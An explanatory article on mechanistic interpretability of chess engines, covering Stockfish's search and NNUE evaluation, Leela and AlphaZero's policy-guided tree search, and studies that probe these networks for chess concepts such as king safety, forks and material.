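# Mechanistic interpretability of chess engines and their learned search heuristics

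## What is inside a chess engine, and which parts are learned?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Strong engines have two main parts, a search that explores possible continuations from the current position and an evaluation that scores the positions the search reaches. For decades programmers wrote both by hand. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, whose evaluation came from a neural network trained on games the program played against itself. DeepMind did not release the code, so volunteers rebuilt the design as an open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Stockfish, the open-source engine that has long dominated computer chess, added a neural network in September 2020.

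A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants are called parameters. A programmer chooses the shape of the calculation and supplies examples, and an automatic training procedure adjusts millions of parameters until the outputs fit the examples. The trained network can judge a chess position very well, but its file contains only numbers, so a person cannot look up how it evaluates pawns or king safety. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what such networks compute, and how. In chess, it studies learned search heuristics, meaning trained knowledge that guides a search or replaces part of it, such as an evaluation of a position or a preference among moves.

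### How an engine chooses a move

Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +200 means White's advantage is worth roughly two extra pawns, as Tang, Davulcu and colleagues explain in *PAWN* (2026), a study of piece values. The Stockfish developers now tie the unit to results, so 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of beating an equal opponent. A static evaluation is a score the engine gives a position without exploring any moves from it.

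Static evaluations can be badly wrong, and engines use search to correct them. Suppose White has only two moves, A (a quiet rook move) and B (a knight capturing a pawn), and Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Static score right after it | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +30 | +55 | +30 |
| B | +110 | −250 | +140 | −250 |

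Without search, the engine would play B and take the pawn. But Black picks the reply that is worst for White, and after B that reply traps the knight. B is therefore worth −250 and A is worth +30, so White should play A. The best line for both sides is called the principal variation, which here is A followed by Black's first reply.

The engine did not need every number in the table. Once it has found that A secures +30, it can reject B after finding a single reply that holds B to −250, without calculating the +140. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer. Chess remains hard to search even with pruning, since just 20 legal moves per turn produce 64 million lines after six turns.

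### Stockfish: a written search and a learned evaluation

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search and adds rules that save much more time at some risk. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) sorts these rules into two groups, forward pruning and reductions. Forward pruning drops a line altogether. Under futility pruning, for instance, the engine abandons a position whose score falls far below what the player can already get elsewhere. Reductions keep a line but search it less deeply. Late move reductions apply to moves near the end of the engine's list, on the assumption that it has put the better moves first. Stockfish repeats the search at increasing depths, and each pruning rule stops applying beyond a set depth, so with enough time the engine returns to lines it skipped.

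Plaskett's puzzle, a composed endgame that White wins by a long forced sequence, shows how the rules can delay an engine in finding a winning move. Maharaj and colleagues gave it to Stockfish 14. At depth 30, after 77 seconds, the engine evaluated White as 2.84 pawns behind, and the winning first move, a knight check, was not among its top five. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, it scored the same check at +3.99. On the third turn of the solution, White sacrifices a knight by giving check with the bishop and letting Black's king take the knight, although other moves would leave White with more material. Maharaj and colleagues think the sacrifice was probably near the end of the move list, so Stockfish searched it less deeply because of late move reductions.

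Nobody had to examine a neural network to reach that explanation, because people wrote Stockfish's pruning and reduction rules and tune them. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project tests over 10,000 potential improvements a year on thousands of processor cores. The best argument for some constant in the search rules may be that it won more test games, but the rules themselves are in the source code, so researchers have to recover only what the networks have learned.

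Stockfish evaluates positions with a learned network called the NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which is small and quick to run because a typical move changes very few of its inputs. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, a blog post with figures from 2021, reports that the network halved the engine's speed, from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million. The better evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. On the unofficial Elo ratings of the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish rose from 3158 to 3326 at the shortest time control between version 11 and version 12, the first with NNUE. (A 100-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 64%.) At the longest time control the gain was only 90 points, perhaps because a deeper search partly makes up for a weaker evaluation. The Stockfish developers removed the hand-written evaluation entirely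 in version 16.1, in February 2024.

### AlphaZero and Leela: a search that a network steers

Leela examined about 40,000 positions a second in cp4space's comparison, less than a thousandth as many as Stockfish, but ran a far larger network on each. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. Chess programmers often call these the policy network and the value network, although they share most of their parameters.

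Both engines use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one position at a time. Each round starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network runs once on that position. Its policy becomes the starting preference among the moves there, and its value travels back up the path, where it enters the average result of every move along the way. At each step down, the engine takes the move *a* with the highest total in this formula, which Maharaj and colleagues give for AlphaZero:

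Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the move's probability from the policy, N(a) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves. C sets how much the engine explores, and it grows slowly during the search.

Take moves A and B again, with C at 1. The policy gives B, the pawn capture, 60% and A 40%. After 16 visits, B has had 11 with an average result of −0.4, and A has had 5 with an average of +0.05. B's total is −0.4 + 0.6 × 4/12 = −0.20. A's is 0.05 + 0.4 × 4/6 = 0.32, so A gets the next visit and will get most of the later ones. At the end, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

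The search can examine a good move too little if the policy gives it a low probability. Maharaj and colleagues also gave Leela a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, and after 60 million positions it still had not found the forced mate. It had spent 92.5% of those positions on lines that begin with a knight capture and 7.4% on the winning check. The policy had given the capture a probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%. Those two probabilities were learned in training, and the source code does not explain them. The low probability was only part of the problem, because the sacrifices in this puzzle pay off only at the very end of the line. When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, compared with around 500 million for Stockfish.

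### The engines in late 2026

The current version of Stockfish is 19, released on 5 September 2026 according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). The Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, which they say could search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Leela reached version 0.32.1 in November 2025, with mainly bug fixes and small speed gains (Leela Chess Zero, *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1*). Version 0.32.0 made a larger change by introducing several interchangeable search algorithms, so a user can now keep the network and swap the search (Leela Chess Zero, *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0*).

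Stockfish is still the leading engine. It beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41 in the final of Season 29 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known engine tournament, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela was not in that final, but it played Stockfish in the previous one, in 2025, and lost with 21 wins, 36 losses and 43 draws. The gap is small enough that Leela sometimes finishes ahead, and Monroe and colleagues list three TCEC events where it won and Stockfish did not, a knockout cup and two Swiss tournaments. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back rank, Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 and Leela at 4080, with a margin of error of 21 points on Leela's rating. Stockfish 19 was not yet rated on that list.

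Much of Leela's recent progress came from the network alone. Monroe and colleagues ran the Leela engine with an older convolutional network of 195 million parameters and with a newer design of about the same size. The engine was over 100 Elo stronger with the newer network at all three time controls they tried. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 Elo over 14 months of development, from version 16 to version 17.

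### How training presses search into a network

Both families of engine use the results of search as training targets. AlphaZero and Leela do it through self-play. The engine plays games against itself, with a full tree search at every move, and stores each position with the visit counts from the search and the final result of the game. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce this loss, which Maharaj and colleagues quote from the AlphaZero work:

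(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value output v with the actual result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The second compares the policy p with π, each move's share of the visits. The last term keeps the parameters small.

In the running example the policy gave A 40% and B 60%. Suppose the finished search gave A 90% of its visits. The policy term is then 0.88, and it would fall to 0.33 if the policy matched the visits exactly. Training therefore moves probability from B to A, and it also affects other positions with a similar capture because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. The new network gives A a higher probability before any search begins. Its searches start from better preferences, reach better conclusions and supply the next round of targets. Monroe and colleagues describe this cycle as distillation, in which the network plus search acts as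 a strong oracle and the network is trained to reproduce the oracle's choices. For their own engine network they skipped the cycle and trained on stored games from a 2024 Leela run that had searched 600 positions per move.

The value output learns from search less directly. It is trained to predict the result of a game in which both players searched before every move.

The developers of Stockfish trained its first NNUE networks on scores from the older, hand-written version of the engine. They recorded the score it gave each position after a search, then trained the network to predict that score without searching. In the table above, the position after B would be labeled −250 instead of +110. Maharaj and colleagues call the result a "search depth multiplier", since each static evaluation now includes some of what a deeper search would have found.

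Stockfish's training has since changed. Stockfish 14 benefited from the collaboration with the Leela project, and for version 19 the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of their hundreds of billions of training positions. They do not specify whether the network used search or scored each position in a single pass. Either way, Stockfish's small network now learns largely from Leela's large one, which was trained through self-play with search.

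None of this determines how a network reaches its answer. A network could match a search result by recognising that knights on a certain square tend to get trapped, or by representing Black's reply internally and reacting to it, with the same training loss either way.

### The hand-written evaluation and its terms

Stockfish's old evaluation function has outlived its use in play, because it gives researchers a list of chess concepts with exact definitions. The function is a sum of terms. For most of them the code holds one value for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and blends the two as pieces leave the board. The source code of Stockfish 11, the last version to rely on hand-written scoring alone, groups the terms like this:

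| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Material | The value of the pieces and pawns on the board |
| Imbalance | Adjustments for combinations of pieces, such as the bishop pair |
| Pawns | Pawn structure: isolated, doubled, backward and connected pawns |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens | Features of each piece type, such as a knight on a protected outpost or a rook on an open file |
| Mobility | How many useful squares the pieces can reach |
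| King safety | The pawn shelter around the king and the enemy pieces that bear on it |
| Threats | Attacks on weak or undefended enemy pieces |
| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, with more credit as they advance |
| Space | Safe central squares on a side's own half of the board |
| Initiative | A correction for how easily the stronger side can make progress |

A researcher can run this code on a million positions and get a number for every term in each position. They can then test whether a network's internal numbers track a concept such as king safety, without needing a grandmaster to label positions by hand.

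The terms in a handwritten evaluation are coarse. Tang and colleagues trained a model to predict a piece's contribution to a position, which they define as the change in Stockfish's score when the piece is removed. The model valued a black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns when a chain of white pawns blocked its diagonal, and another on the same square at 950 because it was helping an attack. A simpler model that used only the piece's type and square gave both 539. A handwritten mobility term would catch some of that difference. A trained network can learn any such dependence that helps it predict results, including ones that chess players have never named.

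### Squares, layers and attention heads

AlphaZero's network is convolutional, meaning that it processes the board by combining information from neighbouring squares step by step. Leela's newer networks are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model splits text into tokens (pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. In the design Monroe and colleagues describe, the tokens are the 64 squares. Each square's list starts as a record of which piece, if any, is there now and was there in each of the previous seven positions.

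The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it in two stages. The attention stage moves information between squares, and the feed-forward stage processes each square's numbers separately. The numbers after each layer are called activations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 activations after every layer.

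Attention heads carry out the exchange, 24 of them in each layer of this network. For every pair of squares a head computes a score:

score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d + bias(i, j)

The query and the key are short lists of d numbers that the head derives from the two squares' activations. Their product is large when square j holds information that is useful to square i. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and square i receives a mix of information from the other squares according to those weights. Monroe and colleagues added the bias for chess, and it depends on the geometry of the board. In one of their examples, White has a rook on c1 and Black has a pinned knight on c5. The product highlights the important pieces, the bias highlights squares a rook's move away from c1, and their sum makes c1 attend to c5. The bias also changes with the stage of the game. In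 one head, it covers many kinds of piece movement early on and mostly king moves in the endgame.

After the last layer, the policy output scores every pair of a starting square and a destination square. The value output averages over all 64 squares and predicts a win, draw or loss. Because each activation belongs to a square, a researcher can examine what information the network stores at a single square, such as f7, and whether it affects the move the network chooses.

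### The basic methods

A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from the activations. To test for the bishop pair, a researcher collects activations from thousands of positions, uses a program to label each position, trains the probe on some of them and checks it on the rest. If a very simple probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an accessible form. Researchers can also use probes to test for future moves. Erik Jenner and colleagues trained probes to predict the third move of the principal variation from the activations before the first move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated their experiments.

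Activation patching tests whether a network's output depends on a particular activation. Jenner and colleagues took a puzzle and made a second version with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that ruins the solution. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the activations of a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the log-odds of the correct move fell. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability, so a fall from 80% to 50% counts as 1.39. A large drop means the output depended on the information stored at that square.

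Ablation sets a component to zero, whether it is a whole attention head or something much smaller. Jenner and colleagues removed a single attention weight, which let the destination square of the first move receive information from the destination square of the third. This reduced the log-odds of the correct move disproportionately.

In steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to a network's activations and observes how its behaviour changes. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. Sandmann and colleagues steered a Leela network against its tendency to play safe moves, and in many puzzles it switched to a winning move it had rejected.

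All of these methods need a researcher who already knows what to look for, but finding features does not. A feature is a direction that a second model finds without labels. This model is trained to represent the activations using only a few directions at a time, so each one is active in few situations. Researchers then look at the positions where a feature is strongest and try to name it. Monroe and colleagues extracted 8,192 features from Maia-3, a network of the same design that predicts human moves. Many matched forks or pins and were active on the squares involved, while others made sense only after the researchers checked which square was active.

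### Four senses of "recovering" a heuristic

A paper's claim to have recovered something from a chess network can mean four things, each of which requires different evidence. King safety can illustrate all four.

Decoding means reading the concept from the network. A probe predicts Stockfish's king-safety score from Leela's activations, in positions the probe wasn't trained on. This shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, since a position's activations contain many facts about the board that don't affect the move.

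To show that a network uses a signal, researchers have to intervene on it. If they weaken the king-safety signal and the network starts choosing moves that ignore threats to its king, while the rest of its play stays much the same, then the signal helps determine which moves it chooses. Patching, ablation and steering all provide this kind of evidence, as long as the intervention does not damage the network in general.

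A description of the computation has to include the intermediate steps, such as which attention heads bring information about the attackers to the king's square, how the next layers weigh it against the defenders, and where the total enters the policy. A good description would predict the network's choices, including its mistakes, in positions nobody has tried. Stockfish's source code already provides such a description for late move reductions, but somebody has to work one out for anything inside a network.

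Teaching means that a person learns an idea and plays better with it in new positions. This does not require describing the computation, because a player can learn from well-chosen examples, as students of chess always have. A complete and correct description can also fail to teach, because an account of how Leela weighs king safety, for example, might run to thousands of small adjustments that no one could apply during a timed game.

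## What has been found inside Stockfish's neural network?

From 2020 until early 2024, Stockfish contained both the hand-written evaluation and the NNUE that was replacing it, so researchers could score a position with each and see where the scores differed. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) did this with version 14.1 in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. They found that the network evaluates king safety in a way the hand-written term does not capture. They also found positions where the network's score reflects a coming fork, promotion or attack without any search. How much these results show depends partly on how the network is built.

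### How a position enters the network

The NNUE receives a position as a long list of inputs, each 1 or 0. An input represents a king on one square and another piece on another. For example, one input is 1 only when White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3. If the king moves to h1, the same knight switches on a different input. Training can therefore give a knight on f3 a different value for each king square. This makes sense because a knight on f3 helps defend a king on g1 but does much less for a king on c1.

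The engine builds two of these lists, one for each king. Pieces count as "own" or "enemy" relative to that king, and the engine turns the board around for Black's list so that one set of parameters works for both colours. In the early 2021 network that cp4space describes, each list has 41,024 entries, 641 for each of the 64 squares the king could occupy. Of those 641, 640 cover ten types of piece on 64 squares, and one is an unused leftover from shogi, the Japanese game for which Yu Nasu invented the design. At most 30 entries in each list are 1, since a board never holds more than 30 pieces besides the kings.

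Version 14 also lists the kings as pieces, giving each list 45,056 entries, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Version 14.1 uses a mirrored variant of this format. The lists leave out a few facts that matter under the rules, such as whether a king may still castle. The engine works without them because it uses the network only for approximate scores at the ends of the lines it searches.

### What one knight move changes

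In the 2021 network, the first layer turns each list into 256 numbers. It stores a column of 256 parameters for every input, and adds the columns of the inputs that are 1 to a starting column that is the same for every position. These columns hold about 10.5 million parameters, and all the later layers together hold about 17,500.

Suppose White's king is on g1, Black's is on g8, and a white knight moves from f3 to an empty e5. In the list around White's king, the entry for a knight on f3 changes from 1 to 0 and the one for a knight on e5 from 0 to 1. Nothing else in that list changes, so the engine subtracts the f3 column and adds the e5 column. If one of the 256 sums was 37, and the two columns hold 12 and 30 at that place, the new sum is 37 − 12 + 30 = 55. The engine does the same for the list around Black's king, where the piece counts as an enemy knight.

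The saving is large, as the cost for one list shows:

| Method | Columns to add or subtract | Single additions or subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| Update after the knight move | 2 | 512 |
| Add up every active column again | up to 30 | up to 7,680 |
| Multiply out the full list, zeros included | 41,024 | about 10.5 million |

A capture changes three entries, because the captured piece disappears as well. When a king moves, the engine has to add up the columns for that king's own list again, because every entry in the list includes the king's square. Most moves in a search are not king moves, and when the search takes a move back, the engine can reverse the same few additions.

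### From the first layer to a score

The engine joins the two sets of 256 numbers, with the side to move first, and clamps each number to the range from 0 to 127. Two of the later layers also clamp their results. Without clamping, the network could only add up separate contributions from the pieces, given where the kings are, so it could not make a knight's value depend on whether an enemy rook stands on d7.

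Clamping makes such combinations possible. For example, a sum might start at −15 and gain 10 from the column for a knight on e4 and 10 from the column for an enemy rook on d7. With only one of these pieces on the board, the sum is −5, which is clamped to 0. With both, it is 5, so the clamped result is above zero only when both pieces are present. Later layers can use it as a signal for that pattern.

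Those later layers are small. In the 2021 network they turn the 512 numbers into 32, then into another 32, and finally into one score. The engine has to run them in full for every position it evaluates, because they have no shortcut like the one for the first layer.

Stockfish 14.1 has eight sets of these later layers, and the engine picks one by counting the pieces on the board. It subtracts one from the count, divides by four and drops the remainder. A position with 29 to 32 pieces goes to sub-network 7, and one with four pieces or fewer goes to sub-network 0. All eight share a first layer, but each can weigh that layer's output differently, so an isolated pawn can count for more in an endgame than in an opening.

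The network also learns a value for each input (a piece on a particular square), separately for each of the eight stages of the game. The engine adds these values directly to the score, bypassing the later layers. A material count is just a sum over the pieces, so these values could supply much of the score by themselves.

### A simple model of the network's scores

Pálsson and Björnsson drew 100,000 random positions from a dataset that Leela had generated. They scored each position without search, using both the NNUE and the hand-written evaluation, and recorded the value of each hand-written term. The dataset is on the Stockfish project's list of training data, so the network may have been trained on some of these positions. This probably matters little, because such a small network cannot memorise billions of positions.

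They then fitted a linear stand-in for each evaluation, a simple formula that predicts the score from a handful of quantities:

score ≈ w₁ × (first quantity) + w₂ × (second quantity) + …

The fitted weights minimize the squared errors. A researcher can interpret these weights directly, unlike the network's own parameters, but the formula describes the network only as well as it predicts the network's scores.

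In the simplest version, the quantities were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Chess books usually give a knight or bishop as 3 pawns, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Both evaluations came out near these values, with the hand-written one slightly higher, especially for the queen, and the network slightly lower. In both, the pieces lost value relative to pawns as the game went on, which fits the fact that a single extra pawn often decides an endgame.

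Earlier work on AlphaZero had found that squared errors understate piece values, so Pálsson and Björnsson repeated the fit with absolute errors and found the same difference between the two evaluations. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, Pálsson (2024) infers that the network gives more weight to where the pieces are and what they can do. That is plausible, but the values are all relative to a pawn, so a network that valued pawns more highly would produce the same chart.

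A more detailed version added yes-or-no facts about each side. As standard chess teaching would suggest, the network's score was higher, other things being equal, for a player who had the bishop pair, controlled an open file, had connected rooks, or faced an opponent with doubled pawns.

### How much the hand-written terms explain

The next stand-in was a weighted sum of the thirteen terms in the hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson measured its accuracy with r², the share of the variation in the scores that the formula accounts for. For the hand-written evaluation, r² was 0.999, as expected, because that evaluation is itself a sum of these terms. For the network, it was 0.497. The best weighted sum of Stockfish's old chess concepts therefore fails to account for about half of the variation in the network's scores.

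Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among partners, to divide the explained part among the terms. Suppose material alone gives an r² of 0.40, king safety alone gives 0.10, and the two together give 0.45. Material adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. King safety gets 0.075 by the same rule, and the two values add up to 0.45. Thirteen terms have too many possible orders to try, so they estimated the averages from a sample.

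| Term | NNUE | Hand-written | Share of the NNUE column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55% |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25% |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7% |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5% |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3% |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 3% |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 | 1% |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 | under 1% |
| Five other terms together | 0.007 | 0.018 | 1% |
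| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 | 100% |

"Winnable" replaced the initiative term used in version 11. It scales down the score in endgames that are hard to win, such as those where each side has one bishop and the two bishops move on squares of opposite colours.

Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full model, and in the hand-written column they do. The NNUE column should add up to about 0.50, but it comes to 0.749. The thesis repeats the same table and r² of 0.497, and its summary states that the terms explain approximately 50%. Neither document explains the difference. The two figures may come from different fits or samples, but it is unclear which is right.

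If the NNUE column is too large only by a constant factor, the shares in the last column of the table are still correct. Material then accounts for 55% of the explained variation in the network and 57% in the hand-written evaluation, so Pálsson and Björnsson's conclusion that the network puts less weight on material is weakly supported. King safety's share still falls from 8.6% in the hand-written evaluation to 2.5% in the network, while the shares of "winnable" and passed pawns are larger in the network.

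The result for "winnable" also needs care, because its weight in the formula was lower for the network than for the hand-written evaluation, but its Shapley value was higher. A weight is the change in score per unit of the term when all other terms are held fixed, while a Shapley value also includes part of the credit the term shares with others. The two results may differ because "winnable" corrects the rest of the score and so depends on it.

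### King safety without the old formula

Pálsson and Björnsson argue that a low figure for king safety means the network evaluates king safety differently, rather than giving it little weight. They manually examined positions where the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides.

In one of Pálsson and Björnsson's examples, Black's queen on a3 and rook on a8 put pressure on the white king on c1. White has five pawns to Black's three, including a passed pawn on d6, and a queen on b2 that helps to defend. The hand-written evaluation scores Black as better, with king safety contributing most to the score. The network gives White a slight advantage, which Pálsson and Björnsson judge to be correct. In a second example, White is attacking but is three pawns down. The hand-written evaluation again scores the attacker as better, while the network gives Black a slight advantage.

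As in these positions, the hand-written term often overrated the danger when a queen or rook could immediately attack the king, while the network gave more realistic scores. The network's design may help, since every input includes the square of a king, so training can adjust each piece's value to the king's position. King safety could then be spread across thousands of small adjustments, with no single number for it.

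That would explain the low Shapley value without implying that the network neglects the king. The evidence is still indirect, because Pálsson and Björnsson do not report how often the network was right when the two disagreed about an attack, and they did not change anything inside the network to find which parameters are responsible. They suggest testing more detailed definitions of king safety, and Pálsson proposes adjusting the old term until it matches the network better. He adds that such a term would need limits, because with enough freedom it would become a copy of the whole network.

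### What probes find after the first layer

The stand-in models use only the network's final score. To look inside the network, Pálsson and Björnsson trained linear probes to predict eight of the hand-written terms, separately from the inputs and from the first layer's outputs. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, tried ten penalty strengths and averaged the results over five data splits. They did not probe the later layers, where the information is more compressed and each position passes through only one of the eight sub-networks.

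Probing the inputs gives a baseline. A probe can read some concepts from them even if the network has learned nothing, because the input list already pairs every piece with a king. Material is the clearest case, since it is close to a plain sum over the pieces. If a probe does better after the first layer than on the inputs, training has probably made the concept easier to read.

The r² rose for all eight concepts, more than fourfold for "winnable" but hardly at all for space. Of the eight, "winnable" has the second-highest Shapley value in the network and space has the lowest, so the first layer seems to develop a concept more when it matters for the score. With only eight concepts, this evidence is only suggestive. Material was the easiest concept to read, and threats and king safety were the hardest.

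Probe accuracy also varied with the number of pieces. For "winnable" and passed pawns, it rose as pieces left the board, when these concepts matter most to a player. For king safety and threats, it stayed low throughout, though it was somewhat higher early in the game and rose again in positions with five to eight pieces.

A low result means that a weighted sum of the first layer's numbers does not reproduce the term. The information is still available, because the input contains the full arrangement of the pieces and a program could compute any of these terms from it. A network this small may also hold a concept in a compressed form that a linear probe cannot separate. A high result has limits too. In 2024, Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish networks without certain concepts and found that probe accuracy was only a moderate guide to a concept's importance in play.

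### Forks and promotions without a search

Some of the disagreements between the two evaluations involved tactics. In one position, Black has two rooks and five pawns against White's rook, knight and four pawns, and so is well ahead on material. But White's knight on e4 can move to f6, where it checks the king on g8 and attacks the rook on d7. Black cannot capture the knight, so the king must move and White takes the rook. Unlike the hand-written evaluation, the network's static score favours White.

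Another example is a race between pawns. White has a king on g6 and pawns on g2 and h6, and Black, to move, has a king on c7 and a pawn on b3. Black pushes the pawn to b2, White pushes to h7, and Black promotes on b1 with check along the diagonal to g6. White has to deal with the check instead of promoting, and Black wins. The network's score again reflects this, although the promotion is two black moves away. Stockfish with the hand-written evaluation would have had to search to find the win.

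The design of the inputs may help explain such results. In the fork position, the list around Black's king has one input for the king on g8 with the enemy knight on e4, and another for the same king with its own rook on d7. A first-layer number that is above zero only when both inputs are present would be a detector for this fork. In the pawn race, a single input combines the white king on g6 with the black pawn on b3. The network could handle both positions by recognising patterns, without representing any future move. Pálsson and Björnsson did not look for such detectors, so this is only a possible explanation.

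It is also unclear how general the ability is. The examples come from positions where the two evaluations disagreed, and the hand-written evaluation was easy to improve on here because Stockfish's programmers left most tactics to the search. A more direct test would move Black's rook from d7 to c7, where the knight check on f6 no longer wins it. If the network's score for White then fell sharply, and similar changes had the same effect across many forks, it would be much clearer that the fork itself matters to the score.

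### Do such tactics require a policy?

Thomas McGrath and colleagues had already found signs of tactical knowledge in AlphaZero's network, including knowledge of whether a player threatens mate. AlphaZero's network learns a policy and a value together, and they suggested that learning which moves are likely may help it represent threats. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that Stockfish's network has no policy output, and conclude that a network can learn such tactics without policy training.

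This is true of the network itself. The NNUE has one output, a score, and is never trained to predict a move. If the fork and promotion examples generalize, a network does not need a policy output to give sensible scores in tactical positions. The explanation for AlphaZero could still be correct, since two networks can acquire the same ability in different ways.

Stockfish's network also gets tactical information from its training. In the fork position, the deep searches that scored positions for the early NNUE networks would already have found the knight check and counted the rook as lost. The network only had to learn that positions like this one have a high score for White. AlphaZero's value output learns from the final results of games, which also depend on every later move, so any single fork gives a much weaker signal.

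Policies may also have influenced the version 14.1 network indirectly. The network in the previous release, version 14, was trained on billions of positions that the Leela project provided, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A policy guides Leela's search, so results from version 14.1 cannot establish that tactical knowledge would appear if no policy had been involved at any stage. One of the first NNUE networks, trained only on scores from the hand-written version of Stockfish, would be a cleaner test, because neither that version's search nor its evaluation contained a policy.

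### How the network has changed since version 14.1

The network that Pálsson and Björnsson studied dates from 2021, and the developers have rebuilt it many times since. The design reached its fifth version with Stockfish 15.1, according to the Stockfish blog, and its sixteenth with Stockfish 19. In one later copy of the source code, Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, the main network's first layer has 3,072 numbers for each king, twelve times as many as in early 2021.

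In version 16.1, the Stockfish developers removed the hand-written evaluation and added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. They dropped this network in version 19 because it had performed poorly in some of the positions it handled.

The inputs changed more fundamentally on 12 November 2025, when the developers added "threat inputs" (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, 2025). Each represents a pair of pieces on particular squares where the first attacks the square of the second. The old king-and-piece inputs remain. The work took more than half a year and drew on experiments in other engines, including Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess. In one test on ARM processors, the new network gained about 14 Elo. The new network shipped with Stockfish 18 on 31 January 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146*, 2026).

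Before this change, the network had to infer from the positions of two pieces whether one attacked the other, and threats were among the concepts that probes recovered least accurately from version 14.1. Now it receives many of these relations directly. The Elo gain is consistent with the older network having represented attacks poorly, but it could also come from having more inputs. The new inputs make each update take more computation, because when the knight goes from f3 to e5, it attacks different pieces than before and may also open or block the lines of bishops, rooks and queens.

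On 2 April 2026, Stockfish's developers added inputs for pawns that block each other head-on, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026). Stockfish 19, released in September, added more inputs for pairs of pawns and removed some threat inputs that the developers had found redundant. Programmers are again choosing to give the network information about threats and blocked pawns, though they no longer decide how much each is worth.

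It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the 2023 comparison on one of these later networks. Pálsson's thesis, from October 2024, still gives the results for version 14.1 and mentions the removal of the hand-written evaluation in a footnote. Researchers could repeat the comparison, because the old evaluation is still in the source code of earlier versions and can score the same positions separately. They would have to change the baseline, because a probe for threats should now do much better on the inputs alone, so a high result after the first layer would be weaker evidence of what the network has learned.

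Stockfish now adjusts its network's scores with a "correction history", which its developers describe as based on patterns found during the search. A study of the network alone therefore leaves out part of the static evaluation used in play. Stockfish's network also now learns largely from Leela's scores, so a concept that probes find in both networks may have passed from Leela to Stockfish. Its presence in both would not show that they learned it independently.

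## Which human concepts did AlphaZero's network learn by itself?

AlphaZero's network started with random parameters and the rules of chess, and it learned only from games against itself. If it represents a human concept such as king safety, then learning to win at chess was enough to produce that representation. By contrast, Stockfish's first NNUE networks learned from scores that a hand-written formula had helped to produce, so traces of chess theory in their successors are not very surprising. Researchers had also found human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but people had produced the data for those networks, and often the labels as well.

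McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in networks saved at intervals during training. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, and one was Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion from 2000 to 2007. They trained AlphaZero for a million steps, each of which adjusted the parameters using 4,096 positions from self-play. Every 1,000 steps, the latest network replaced the one playing new games. They examined the network without its tree search, so their results describe its initial assessment of a position, which search could change before AlphaZero chose a move in a match.

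### Probing every layer at every stage

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. They used the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and programmed another 116 concepts themselves. Some of these are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player to move has the bishop pair or can capture the enemy queen. Others are counts, such as the difference in the number of pawns each side has.

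The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions, using the activations after a single layer. The training minimises this quantity, averaged over the positions:

(g(z) − c)² + λ Σ|w|

Here z is the list of activations, g(z) is the probe's prediction, c is the concept's true value, and w is the list of the probe's weights. The second term penalises large weights and drives many of them to zero, so the probe is called sparse. A sparse probe is less able to construct a concept by combining information from many activations, so its success is better evidence that the network has already computed the concept.

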